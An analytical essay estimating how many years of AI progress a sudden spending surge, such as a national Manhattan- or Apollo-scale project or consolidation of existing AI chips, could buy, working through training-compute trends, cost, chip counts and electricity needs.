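# How many years of AI progress a sudden spending surge could buy

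## What it means to measure a jump in years of progress

A spending surge in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in spending much faster than the existing trend. A government might start a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a company might spend a hundred times more on one model than anyone had before. Governments, AI companies and people who work on AI safety all have reason to ask how far ahead such a surge would put whoever paid for it. Rivals might hope to close a lead of a year or two, but a lead of decades could give one country or company power that nobody else could check.

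By one simple argument, even a very large spending surge would bring AI progress forward by only a few years. AI systems improve roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them, and that computing power already grows several-fold every year, so the ordinary trend would soon reach the same level.

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers find good values for them through training, in which a computer works through a large amount of text or other data and adjusts the numbers a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

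An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold jump is two OOMs and a ten-thousandfold jump is four. The number of OOMs in any multiplier is its base-ten logarithm, log10. A fivefold jump is about 0.7 OOMs, because ten to the power 0.7 is about five.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each year, rather than increasing by the same amount. Training compute for the largest models has grown roughly this way for many years. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* puts the pace at about 4.5-fold a year, which can be rounded to fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), for most calculations.

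### The unit and where it comes from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures technological jumps in years. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level extrapolated from past progress. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the full range of human abilities.

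For an exponential trend the conversion takes one line:

years of trend = log10(multiplier) / yearly growth in OOM

If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold surge is worth about 2.9 years of growth at the trend rate. This is the base-10 logarithm of 100, which is 2, divided by the base-10 logarithm of 5, which is about 0.7.

AI Impacts' first example is chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and rates them in Elo points, the scale that human players use. The best program's rating rose by a fairly steady number of points a year, apart from a jump in 2007 that AI Impacts put at a bit over five years of progress. The group's later *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and reduces it to four years. At about the same time, a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the association moved some programs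 from a 1.2 GHz machine to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory. Part of the jump therefore came from better hardware, which makes it a small example of what a spending surge does. The revision also shows how easily the estimate of a jump this size can change when someone rechecks the data.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the unit much more widely, covering 38 trends from bridge spans to book production. The researchers calculated a rate of past progress for each trend, then used it to work out how many years early each new data point came. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

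That last subtraction barely matters when the jump is a century, but for AI it can remove most of the gain. A surge takes time to carry out, and the ordinary trend would have continued meanwhile, so the lead over trend is the years of trend the surge buys minus the calendar years it takes. A hundredfold surge buys 2.9 years of trend, so if it needs two years of building and training, the lead is only 0.9 years.

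AI Impacts classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. Smaller jumps, such as the one in chess, fall below the scale. The researchers picked 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, but only 20 had one of ten years or more. Just ten events produced a jump of over a century that was clearly outside the earlier trend. Because of how they chose the trends, the researchers treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by using a list of 50 technologies that he considered random enough, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. He relied on his own reading of each history rather than measuring years, so his figure is not strictly comparable with those from AI Impacts.

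Measuring jumps in years of progress doesn't work for every change. It fails when a measure starts from zero, because any first step would equal infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. It also misses lasting changes in the rate of progress. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, which mattered more in the long run than any single point above the earlier trend. If a spending surge sped up all later AI research, the years of progress gained by the time it ended would similarly understate its effect.

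### Why the steepness of the trend decides the answer

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858, displaced 32,160 tons. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long series for ships in general, so it compared the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships, whose record stood at 5,829 tons in 1852. The proxy looks fair, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only about 4% bigger than the largest warships of its day. The *Great Eastern* was about five and a half times as heavy as the record warship, which put it 407 years ahead of the exponential trend in warship size.

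A factor of 5.5 made the ship four centuries early because warships grew so slowly. Together, the two numbers imply a trend of about 0.4% a year. The estimate depends heavily on the period used to measure that trend. From 1804 to 1852, the record rose from 4,200 tons to 5,829, or about 0.7% a year, and at that rate the ship was some 240 years early.

A different curve shrinks the jump far more. Grace (2020) noted that a hyperbola fits the warship data better than an exponential, with sizes accelerating towards an asymptote in the late 1860s. For one measure of tonnage, the hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869. On that curve, a ship of any size would have appeared by then, so a ship from 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of the trend. For displacement, the maximum is 13 years.

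Neither extrapolation matched what happened next. According to AI Impacts, no ship beat the *Great Eastern* for length until 1899, or for gross tonnage until 1901, so its actual lead was a little over forty years. Measuring a jump in years of trend compares it with the past rate of progress, which may not continue. The ship was also a financial failure, and AI Impacts attributes its size to some mixture of technical innovation and poor business sense. A spending surge in AI could likewise produce a large jump without being a good investment.

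On the training-compute trend, which grows by 0.7 OOM a year, the same 5.5-fold jump (0.74 OOM) equals about one year of progress. The table below gives the equivalent for a hundredfold jump, along with the jump that would equal ten years of progress on each trend. The doubling every two years is the pace of Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, reported the doubling every 3.4 months for the largest training runs of that period.

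| Trend | Growth in OOM per year | Years of trend in a hundredfold jump | Jump worth ten years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship displacement, 0.4% a year | 0.0018 | about 1,100 | 1.04-fold |
| Doubling every two years | 0.15 | 13 | 32-fold |
| Fivefold a year | 0.70 | 2.9 | about 10 million-fold |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 1.06 | 1.9 | about 42 billion-fold |

If training compute were growing only at the pace of Moore's law, a hundredfold surge would amount to at least ten years of progress. With compute growing fivefold a year, it falls far short, because a ten-year jump would take 5^10, or about 9.8 million, times the compute. If the original training run cost $1 billion and chip prices stayed constant, the larger run would cost around $10 quadrillion, more than eighty times what the world economy produces in a year.

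The AI trend is so steep that ordinary progress already includes what would be enormous jumps in other fields. This makes a surge hard to distinguish from the trend, but it doesn't mean that AI is changing slowly.

### The argument as it stood in 2020

A clear version of the argument about AI spending dates from 2020, when the most expensive AI projects cost around $100 million. Suppose the United States had secretly been running a Manhattan Project for AI for the previous five years and would finish it the next day. Such a project might cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. That is four orders of magnitude, or slightly under four years of progress at the pace in *AI and Compute*.

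The sum is easy to check:

1. A doubling every 3.4 months is 12 / 3.4, or 3.53 doublings a year.
2. Two to the power 3.53 is about 11.5, so training compute grew 11.5-fold a year.
3. The base-ten logarithm of 11.5 is 1.06, so the trend rose by 1.06 OOM a year.
4. Four OOMs at 1.06 a year is 3.8 years.

Counting in doublings leads to the same place: a factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, and at 3.4 months each they take 45 months.

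This is the most favourable case for a surprise because the project is secret and finishes suddenly. It works out of sight for five years, so nobody subtracts those years, and the whole 3.8 years counts as lead. That is still well short of ten years, which explains a blunt remark from the same period that ten thousand times the compute is not a discontinuity.

Even if training compute grew much more slowly than it did in 2018, these jumps would still be worth less than ten years of progress. At fivefold growth a year, a ten-thousandfold jump (four OOMs) is worth 5.7 years rather than 3.8. It stays under ten years as long as compute grows more than about 2.5-fold a year. For a hundredfold jump, the threshold is 1.6-fold.

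A more recent version of the thought experiment gives a similar result. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the research group Epoch AI argues that a US government project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest run at the time of writing. Five hundredfold is 2.7 OOMs, or 3.9 years of trend at fivefold a year. The jump is twenty times smaller than the one people imagined in 2020, but the trend is also slower, and the two differences almost cancel. However, the trend would have delivered much of that gain by the end of 2027 anyway. The same run would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, or 5.7 years of trend at fivefold a year, and the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release. Measured from that release, the project would be about one year ahead of trend.

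Another argument is that a sensible developer would not go straight to a run 10,000 times larger than any before it, because a trial run at 100 times the old scale adds only 1% to the cost and shows whether the method works. The 10,000-fold jump would then happen in two steps of two orders of magnitude each. This is persuasive about what the developer would know, but less so about what everyone else would know, since they would see the intermediate step only if the developer published it, which a secret project would not do.

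The ten-year bar may also be a poor fit for AI. AI Impacts chose it for a survey of technologies that include pyramids and sailing ships, and AI changes much more in a few years than most of those did. GPT-2, released in February 2019, could write a passable paragraph and not much more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass a simulated bar exam. A government with a lead of that size over its rivals would have a very large advantage, even though a four-year jump falls short of the bar. So the argument, if it works, rules out leads of decades but doesn't show that a lead of a few years would be harmless.

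### The premises

The 2020 calculation converts dollars to years in a couple of sentences and relies on several undefended assumptions. Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. The surge is bounded. Nobody can multiply AI spending without limit, because the money and the physical resources have to come from an economy of finite size. In 2020 the gap between the largest projects and a plausible national effort was a factor of 10,000. The gap narrows as ordinary spending grows.

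2. Money becomes compute. The sum treats four OOMs of dollars as four OOMs of training compute. That holds only if the buyer can get the chips, power and buildings at something like the old price, and puts the same share of the money into the training run. If prices rise under the pressure of the surge, the jump in compute is smaller than the jump in spending, and the argument gets stronger.

3. Capability follows the logarithm of training compute. The formula measures a jump in an input, and what people care about is what the resulting system can do. The years carry over from one to the other only if each further OOM adds about the same amount of capability, whether it arrives in eighteen months or overnight. The premise also assumes that compute stands in for the rest of progress. Better algorithms arrive every year as well, and a surge in spending does not automatically bring them forward.

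4. No threshold intervenes. Smooth progress on a general scale can still carry a system past a point where a small further gain has a much larger effect. A language model's error in predicting text may fall along a steady curve while its ability to write working code goes from useless to useful within a short stretch of it. Several of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found involve something like this, among them the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. If AI has such a point within reach of a surge, then two or three years of trend could be worth far more than the same two or three years were worth before.

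## How large a spending surge is still possible

The cost of a hundredfold surge depends on which kind of spending grows. Training one leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A leading company spends roughly a hundred times that on computing each year, and the whole industry invests about twenty times as much as that company spends. One company could probably pay for a hundredfold increase in spending on a single model's training, but the same increase in the whole industry's investment would take most of the world's economic output.

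### What the surge multiplies

A developer makes a model in a final training run, one long computation that follows many smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that this cost grows 2.4-fold a year. In 2026 the cost is roughly $500 million, though the largest runs may cost twice that. A hundredfold increase from $500 million would bring the cost to $50 billion.

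That price, like rent, covers only the part of the computers' working life that the run uses. If chips last four years and a run takes 100 days, the run uses about a fifteenth of their life. A developer who had to buy the machines outright would therefore need about $7 billion for a $500 million run. A run 100 times larger would need about $700 billion of machines, although the developer could use them for other work afterwards.

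A company's yearly compute bill covers final training runs, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Later results are consistent with that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, which together with the loss implies costs of about $21 billion, or $84 billion a year. Compute was only part of those costs, so $84 billion is a rough upper limit on OpenAI's yearly rate of compute spending.

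Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings. Anthropic's spending for the calendar year will be well below that, because it spent $8.945 billion in the whole first half (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year deals (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The $40 billion therefore somewhat overstates how much computing Anthropic gets, but it is a fair baseline for what a leading company pays.

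The usual measure of industry spending is capital expenditure on chips and data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 total for the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at nearly $700 billion. Some of that pays for leases and power contracts that will only provide capacity later. Epoch AI expects the yearly rate, including other spenders, to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts about $7.6 trillion over 2026 to 2031, an average of almost $1.3 trillion a year, according to Research & Development World.

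These bases overlap because much of the industry's investment pays for the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Adding the figures together would count some of the same chips twice.

### What a country could spend

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual yardsticks for a national effort. Epoch AI puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of US GDP in a year, and NASA's budget at the peak of Apollo at 0.8%. With US GDP at about $32 trillion, those shares come to roughly $128 billion and $256 billion a year.

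A full war economy is the outer limit. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40% of its GDP on defence, and the same share of GDP today would be almost $13 trillion. The wartime spending covered soldiers, ships, aircraft, fuel and food, and about 1% of it went to the Manhattan Project. No country has put close to 40% of its output into a single technology.

The table divides each ceiling by each base. The 2020 ceilings use a US GDP of $21 trillion. The 2020 cost of a final run is extrapolated back from the 2026 figure, assuming costs grew 2.4-fold a year. The $100 million project is the base used in the 2020 argument.

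| Base | Size | Manhattan share (0.4%) | Apollo share (0.8%) | War economy (about 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final run, 2020 | $3 million | 28,000-fold | 56,000-fold | 2.8 million-fold |
| Largest AI project, 2020 | $100 million | 840-fold | 1,700-fold | 84,000-fold |
| One final run, 2026 | $500 million | 260-fold | 510-fold | 26,000-fold |
| Machines for that run, bought outright | $7 billion | 18-fold | 37-fold | 1,800-fold |
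| One company's yearly compute, 2026 | $40 billion | 3.2-fold | 6.4-fold | 320-fold |
| Industry's yearly investment, 2026 | $1 trillion | 0.13-fold | 0.26-fold | 13-fold |

Multiplying Anthropic's bill by a hundred would bring it to $4 trillion a year, which is an eighth of US GDP and nearly a third of war-economy spending. An Apollo-sized budget would multiply the bill by only about six. Even if the money bought compute at today's prices, that increase would equal a little over one year of growth at the trend rate of fivefold a year.

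Spending on the scale of the historical projects would not be a surge for the AI industry as a whole, because AI companies and their suppliers already invest about four times what an Apollo-sized programme would cost. Epoch AI puts the total at almost 1% of gross world product, which is larger than the share of US output that went to NASA at the peak of the Moon programme. A hundredfold increase would cost $100 trillion a year, most of what the world produces.

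### How ordinary growth used up the room

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at about 92 times that rate. The company has already been through a large spending surge, but it looked like the ordinary trend because Anthropic's main rival was growing at a similar pace.

This growth has also made a further hundredfold rise much harder. A hundred times Anthropic's 2023 bill was $43 billion, or 0.16% of US GDP, less than half the Manhattan Project's peak share. A hundred times its current bill is 12.5% of GDP. If the bill grows fourfold again in the coming year, a hundred times that will be about 48% of GDP, a larger share than the United States spent on the Second World War.

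Room for a surge can be measured in orders of magnitude, like the surge itself:

room = log10(ceiling / base)

The room for a spending surge shrinks as compute spending grows and expands as GDP grows. An Apollo-sized budget is now 0.81 orders of magnitude (OOM) larger than Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI finds that this spending grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 OOM, while GDP growth of 5% a year, before adjusting for inflation, adds only 0.02 OOM of room. At that pace, the room would disappear in about 1.4 years, and Anthropic by itself would be spending at the Apollo rate in early 2028.

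OpenAI's plans suggest a later date. The company expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan 2026). If it spends $50 billion in the first year, its spending would have to grow about 65% a year to reach that total, far below the recent threefold annual growth. On that path, OpenAI would pass an Apollo-sized budget around 2030. Such plans change quickly, however. Five months earlier, the company had given investors a target of about $600 billion, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same things.

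The secret project in the 2020 thought experiment would have spent $200 billion a year, about 1% of US GDP and slightly more than Apollo's peak share. The same share of today's GDP over five years is about $1.5 trillion, less than twice what OpenAI alone plans to spend over a similar period. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, though Rijo notes that they stretch over two decades.

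The same process lies behind the training-compute trend. Epoch AI finds that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending. The cost of a training run has grown 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 OOM, which is more than half of the yearly growth in compute. Developers kept to the trend largely by spending money that a later surge could otherwise have added. This supports the argument that a surge can't get far ahead of the trend, but it also means that the trend will reach the same ceilings.

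### Taking over other people's chips

A government or company can also enlarge its largest project by gathering chips that others already use, rather than building anything new. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15% of the operating total.

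If OpenAI took over every other operating chip, it would have seven to nine times as much compute. Merging with the four other leading developers would give it only about three and a half times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, but the ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

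Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that consolidation alone, under a US national project, would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five and bring scaling forward by about a year. The calculation assumes that the project would give its largest training run the same share of its compute as before.

Some consolidation happens without government intervention. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built for its own models. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site.

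A forced merger would provide more compute, but the chips would be hard to combine in a single training run because they sit in many places and come from several designers, including Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Their current users would also lose access to them. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates in 2025 suggested that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

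Consolidation will become less useful as the leading companies grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This could happen sooner, because more recent Epoch AI data show that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grows at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years.

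If the leaders hold 20% of the world's compute, taking over everyone else's chips would multiply their compute by five, but if they hold 80%, it would add only a quarter. At that point they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips, so the trend would probably slow down, and any jump still possible would be worth more years of progress at the slower rate.

### Putting more of the chips into one run

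Even the largest final training run uses a small part of its developer's compute. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs of released models. In 2025, the company split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. If final runs still took less than half of research compute, together they used less than a quarter of the company's compute that year.

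Anthropic puts a larger share of its compute spending into research than OpenAI does. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, it spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Shutting down its products would therefore free up a smaller share of its compute than it would at OpenAI.

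The size of a single run gives a better idea of what concentration could add. Epoch AI puts the largest known run of mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips behind a run like that follows in three steps:

1. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training gets about 40% of that in practice.
2. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.
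3. Dividing 4 × 10^26 by that figure gives about 116,000 chips.

OpenAI had fifteen times that many at the end of 2025. The next table shows how much larger a 100-day run on each group of chips could have been than Grok 3's, assuming that the chips could all work together at the same efficiency.

| Chips used for one 100-day run, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Size relative to Grok 3's run |
|---|---|---|
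| Half of OpenAI's (its research share) | 0.87 million | 7.5-fold |
| All of OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 15-fold |
| Half of the five laboratories' | 3.1 million | 26-fold |
| All of the five laboratories' | 6.1 million | 53-fold |
| All operating AI chips in the world | 12 to 16 million | 104- to 138-fold |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft use some of these chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that the two developers may be unable to switch that capacity to research.

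### Ways to a hundredfold run

Without new money, only the last row of the table reaches a hundredfold increase in 100 days. It would need almost every AI chip in the world, including those in China, so it isn't a realistic plan for any government. The same shortage of chips makes a $50 billion run less affordable than it looks. A run a hundred times the size of Grok 3's needs 11.6 million H100-equivalents for over three months, and nobody could have rented that many at the normal price.

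The five laboratories could get there together by training for longer. With all of their chips on one run, they would need about 190 days, during which they would have to stop serving customers and stop all other research. The extra 90 days would also shorten the lead by a quarter of a year.

Another way is for one company to get an Apollo-sized budget and use all its chips for a single training run. The budget is about five times OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. If final runs still take the same small share of the company's chips, and if five times the money rents five times the compute, a run on the whole enlarged fleet would be about 77 times the usual size. Extending the run from 100 days to 130 would make it 100 times the usual size. At the end of 2025, though, a 77-fold run would have taken about 9 million H100-equivalents, more than half of all those operating. The company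 would have to outbid most of the world's other users, so the new money would largely go toward bringing existing compute under its control.

A government that wanted to keep AI products running could take only the half of each laboratory's chips used for research, which would allow a 26-fold run if the other four laboratories divide their compute as OpenAI does. A hundredfold run would take nearly four times as many chips. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold in 2025, so the laboratories might get there in a year of very fast building, but the ordinary trend would continue during that year too. The laboratories would also have to stop the experiments that produce better algorithms and show whether a very large run is likely to work. Epoch AI suggests that the need for such tests may be part of why training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer, and required much more human effort, than the company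 expected.

Stopping the products would also be expensive. At third-quarter rates, 100 days without sales would cost OpenAI about $11 billion in revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so it would lose about $18 billion. These losses are small compared with an Apollo-sized budget, and a government could easily cover them. But OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, who would notice at once if its products disappeared, so a project that took over its whole fleet would be very hard to keep secret.

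## From money to training compute, and how far ahead of the trend it lands

A budget comes in dollars, while the trend it has to beat is a count of arithmetic operations. Six factors connect the two:

training compute = budget × share spent on hardware × operations per second per dollar × seconds of training × utilisation × gain from number format

Arden Berg and Anson Ho gave each factor a value in Epoch AI's July 2025 study of a US national project. Their project would receive the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of Apollo, which they put at $244 billion a year. It would spend that much for three years, then use all of its hardware for a single 100-day training run.

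| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Budget over three years | $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | $974 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Operations per second per dollar | 2.2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second |
| Length of run | 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10^29 operations |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 operations |
| Number format | 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

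The sum in the first row accounts for better chips. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, so it buys 1.3 times as much in the second year as in the first, and 1.69 times as much in the third. Three years of spending then buy as much computing power as 3.99 years would at the first year's prices.

### How much each factor matters

Few of these values are certain, but errors in them change the answer only a little because it is measured on a logarithmic scale. If one value is off by a factor of two, the answer moves by 0.3 OOM, or about five months of trend at fivefold growth a year. A factor that stays the same before and after the surge doesn't affect the jump. For example, a developer whose chips always run at 40% of their theoretical speed still gets a hundred times the compute from a hundred times the chips.

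The share spent on hardware probably rises in a surge, because a project with a hundred times the money would not hire a hundred times as many researchers. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* puts hardware at 47 to 67% of the development cost and research staff at 29 to 49%, with energy making up the rest. If hardware starts at 60% of the budget and spending on everything else only doubles, a hundredfold budget buys about 165 times the hardware rather than 100 times, which puts training compute about four months further ahead of the trend.

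How many operations per second a dollar buys depends on what the price covers. Berg and Ho's figure implies about $45,000 for an H100. Epoch AI uses $26,000 as the 2025 price of the chip alone, so Berg and Ho's figure seems to include servers and networking. Performance per dollar now appears to be improving faster than they assumed. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, but using that rate raises the result only from 1.2 to 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

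When a government buys its chips can matter more than the average rate at which performance per dollar improves. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A government that spent its whole budget just before a new generation arrived would get less compute for its money than if it had waited.

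Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves in practice. It may fall as clusters grow, because chips spend more time waiting for one another's results. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that such delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, so a run of 10^29 FLOP would be below the cap.

The last factor comes from storing each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which lets an H100 do twice as many operations a second. Developers can make this gain only once. The web page *My picture of the present in AI* treats 8-bit training as probably the norm for leading models already. It calculates that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a plausible amount of training compute for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*,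 there is little or no room to shrink the formats further. A comparison between current models and a training run from a surge that starts now should therefore leave out the doubling.

### The national project's run and its electricity

Berg and Ho checked their budget calculation against the number of chips American buyers were likely to have. They valued the AI hardware then in the United States at about $99 billion and used the trend in Nvidia's revenue to project average purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together, the existing and projected hardware came to around 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that those chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With 8-bit numbers and the 40% utilisation from their budget calculation, I get 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

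The projected purchases almost equal the project's budget. The project would take over chips that American companies were going to buy anyway rather than add to world demand, which makes it more reasonable to hold chip prices constant in the calculation. Chip production has since grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly 13 million of them new. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock would exceed 50 million by the end of the year, and the project would need about half of it.

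Berg and Ho estimated the electricity requirement at 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 GW. They noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They concluded that chips would run short before power did.

Their power figure of 7.4 GW looks too low. It was multiplied by the 40% utilisation factor, as if a chip working at 40% of its theoretical speed drew only 40% of its power. In practice it draws much more, because moving data and waiting for other chips also use electricity. Without that factor, the figure is 18.5 GW. Scaling up from OpenAI's fleet gives a similar result. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 27 million would need about 30 GW, or 15 GW if the chips were twice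 as efficient by 2027.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the United States will together need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. A project that used most of the country's AI chips would need most of that power. No single site could provide it, so the training run would have to connect many sites. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI lists none that will exceed 3.7 million before 2028.

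### From years of trend to lead over trend

The project's 500-fold jump over Grok 3 is worth 3.9 years of trend at fivefold growth a year, but the end of 2027 was two and a half years away when Berg and Ho wrote:

lead over trend = 3.9 − 2.5 = 1.4 years

Berg and Ho describe the project as around two years ahead of schedule. The difference comes from the growth rate used for the trend. At the fourfold growth a year that Epoch AI used in its earlier work, a 500-fold rise would take 4.5 years, which leaves a lead of 2.0 years.

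Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The next table applies that range to the three run sizes from the study and subtracts the same two and a half years from each.

| Size of run | Jump over Grok 3 | Lead at 4× a year | Lead at 5× a year | Lead at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 300-fold | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
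| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 500-fold | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 750-fold | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

The lead also depends on which model is the baseline. A week after the study came out, xAI released Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. With Grok 4 as the baseline, the jump is 400-fold, and the lead over a trend of fivefold annual growth falls to 1.2 years.

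A 500-fold rise in two and a half years means growth of twelvefold a year, compared with fivefold on the trend. On a logarithmic scale, that is about one and a half times as fast, so the project gains roughly half a year on the trend for every year it runs. Any delay would shrink the lead, and if the run finished in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027, with no increase in size, the lead would disappear.

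A more recent forecast gives the project a slightly longer lead. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and those of 2028 at 2 × 10^28, which is growth of about 3.9-fold a year. The 2028 models would use a tenth as much compute as the project's run, and at the same pace developers would need another 1.7 years to catch up.

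### Which trend to use

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, gives several growth rates one might use in the formula. The table applies them to a hundredfold surge. The rate for the largest data centre comes from a record that has doubled every seven months since 2024.

| Trend | Growth a year | Years of trend in a hundredfold jump | Lead if the surge takes two years |
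|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 11.5 | 9.5 |

For most questions about a single very capable model, training compute is the right comparison because it shows when somebody would have trained a model that large anyway.

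Training cost is a suitable measure for questions about budgets, such as when a company would ordinarily spend $50 billion on one run. The 3.5-fold rate describes recent growth. The slower 2.4-fold rate comes from a longer record of large models going back to 2016, and on that trend a hundredfold rise in cost equals 5.3 years of growth.

Training compute grows faster than cost because chips improve. Cost grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2, close to the growth in compute. A surge that raises spending a hundredfold over two years also benefits from two years of better chips, so if prices don't rise, it ends with about 220 times the compute. That equals 3.4 years of growth at the compute trend, a lead of 1.4 years. A hundredfold rise in compute over the same two years would give a lead of only 0.9 years.

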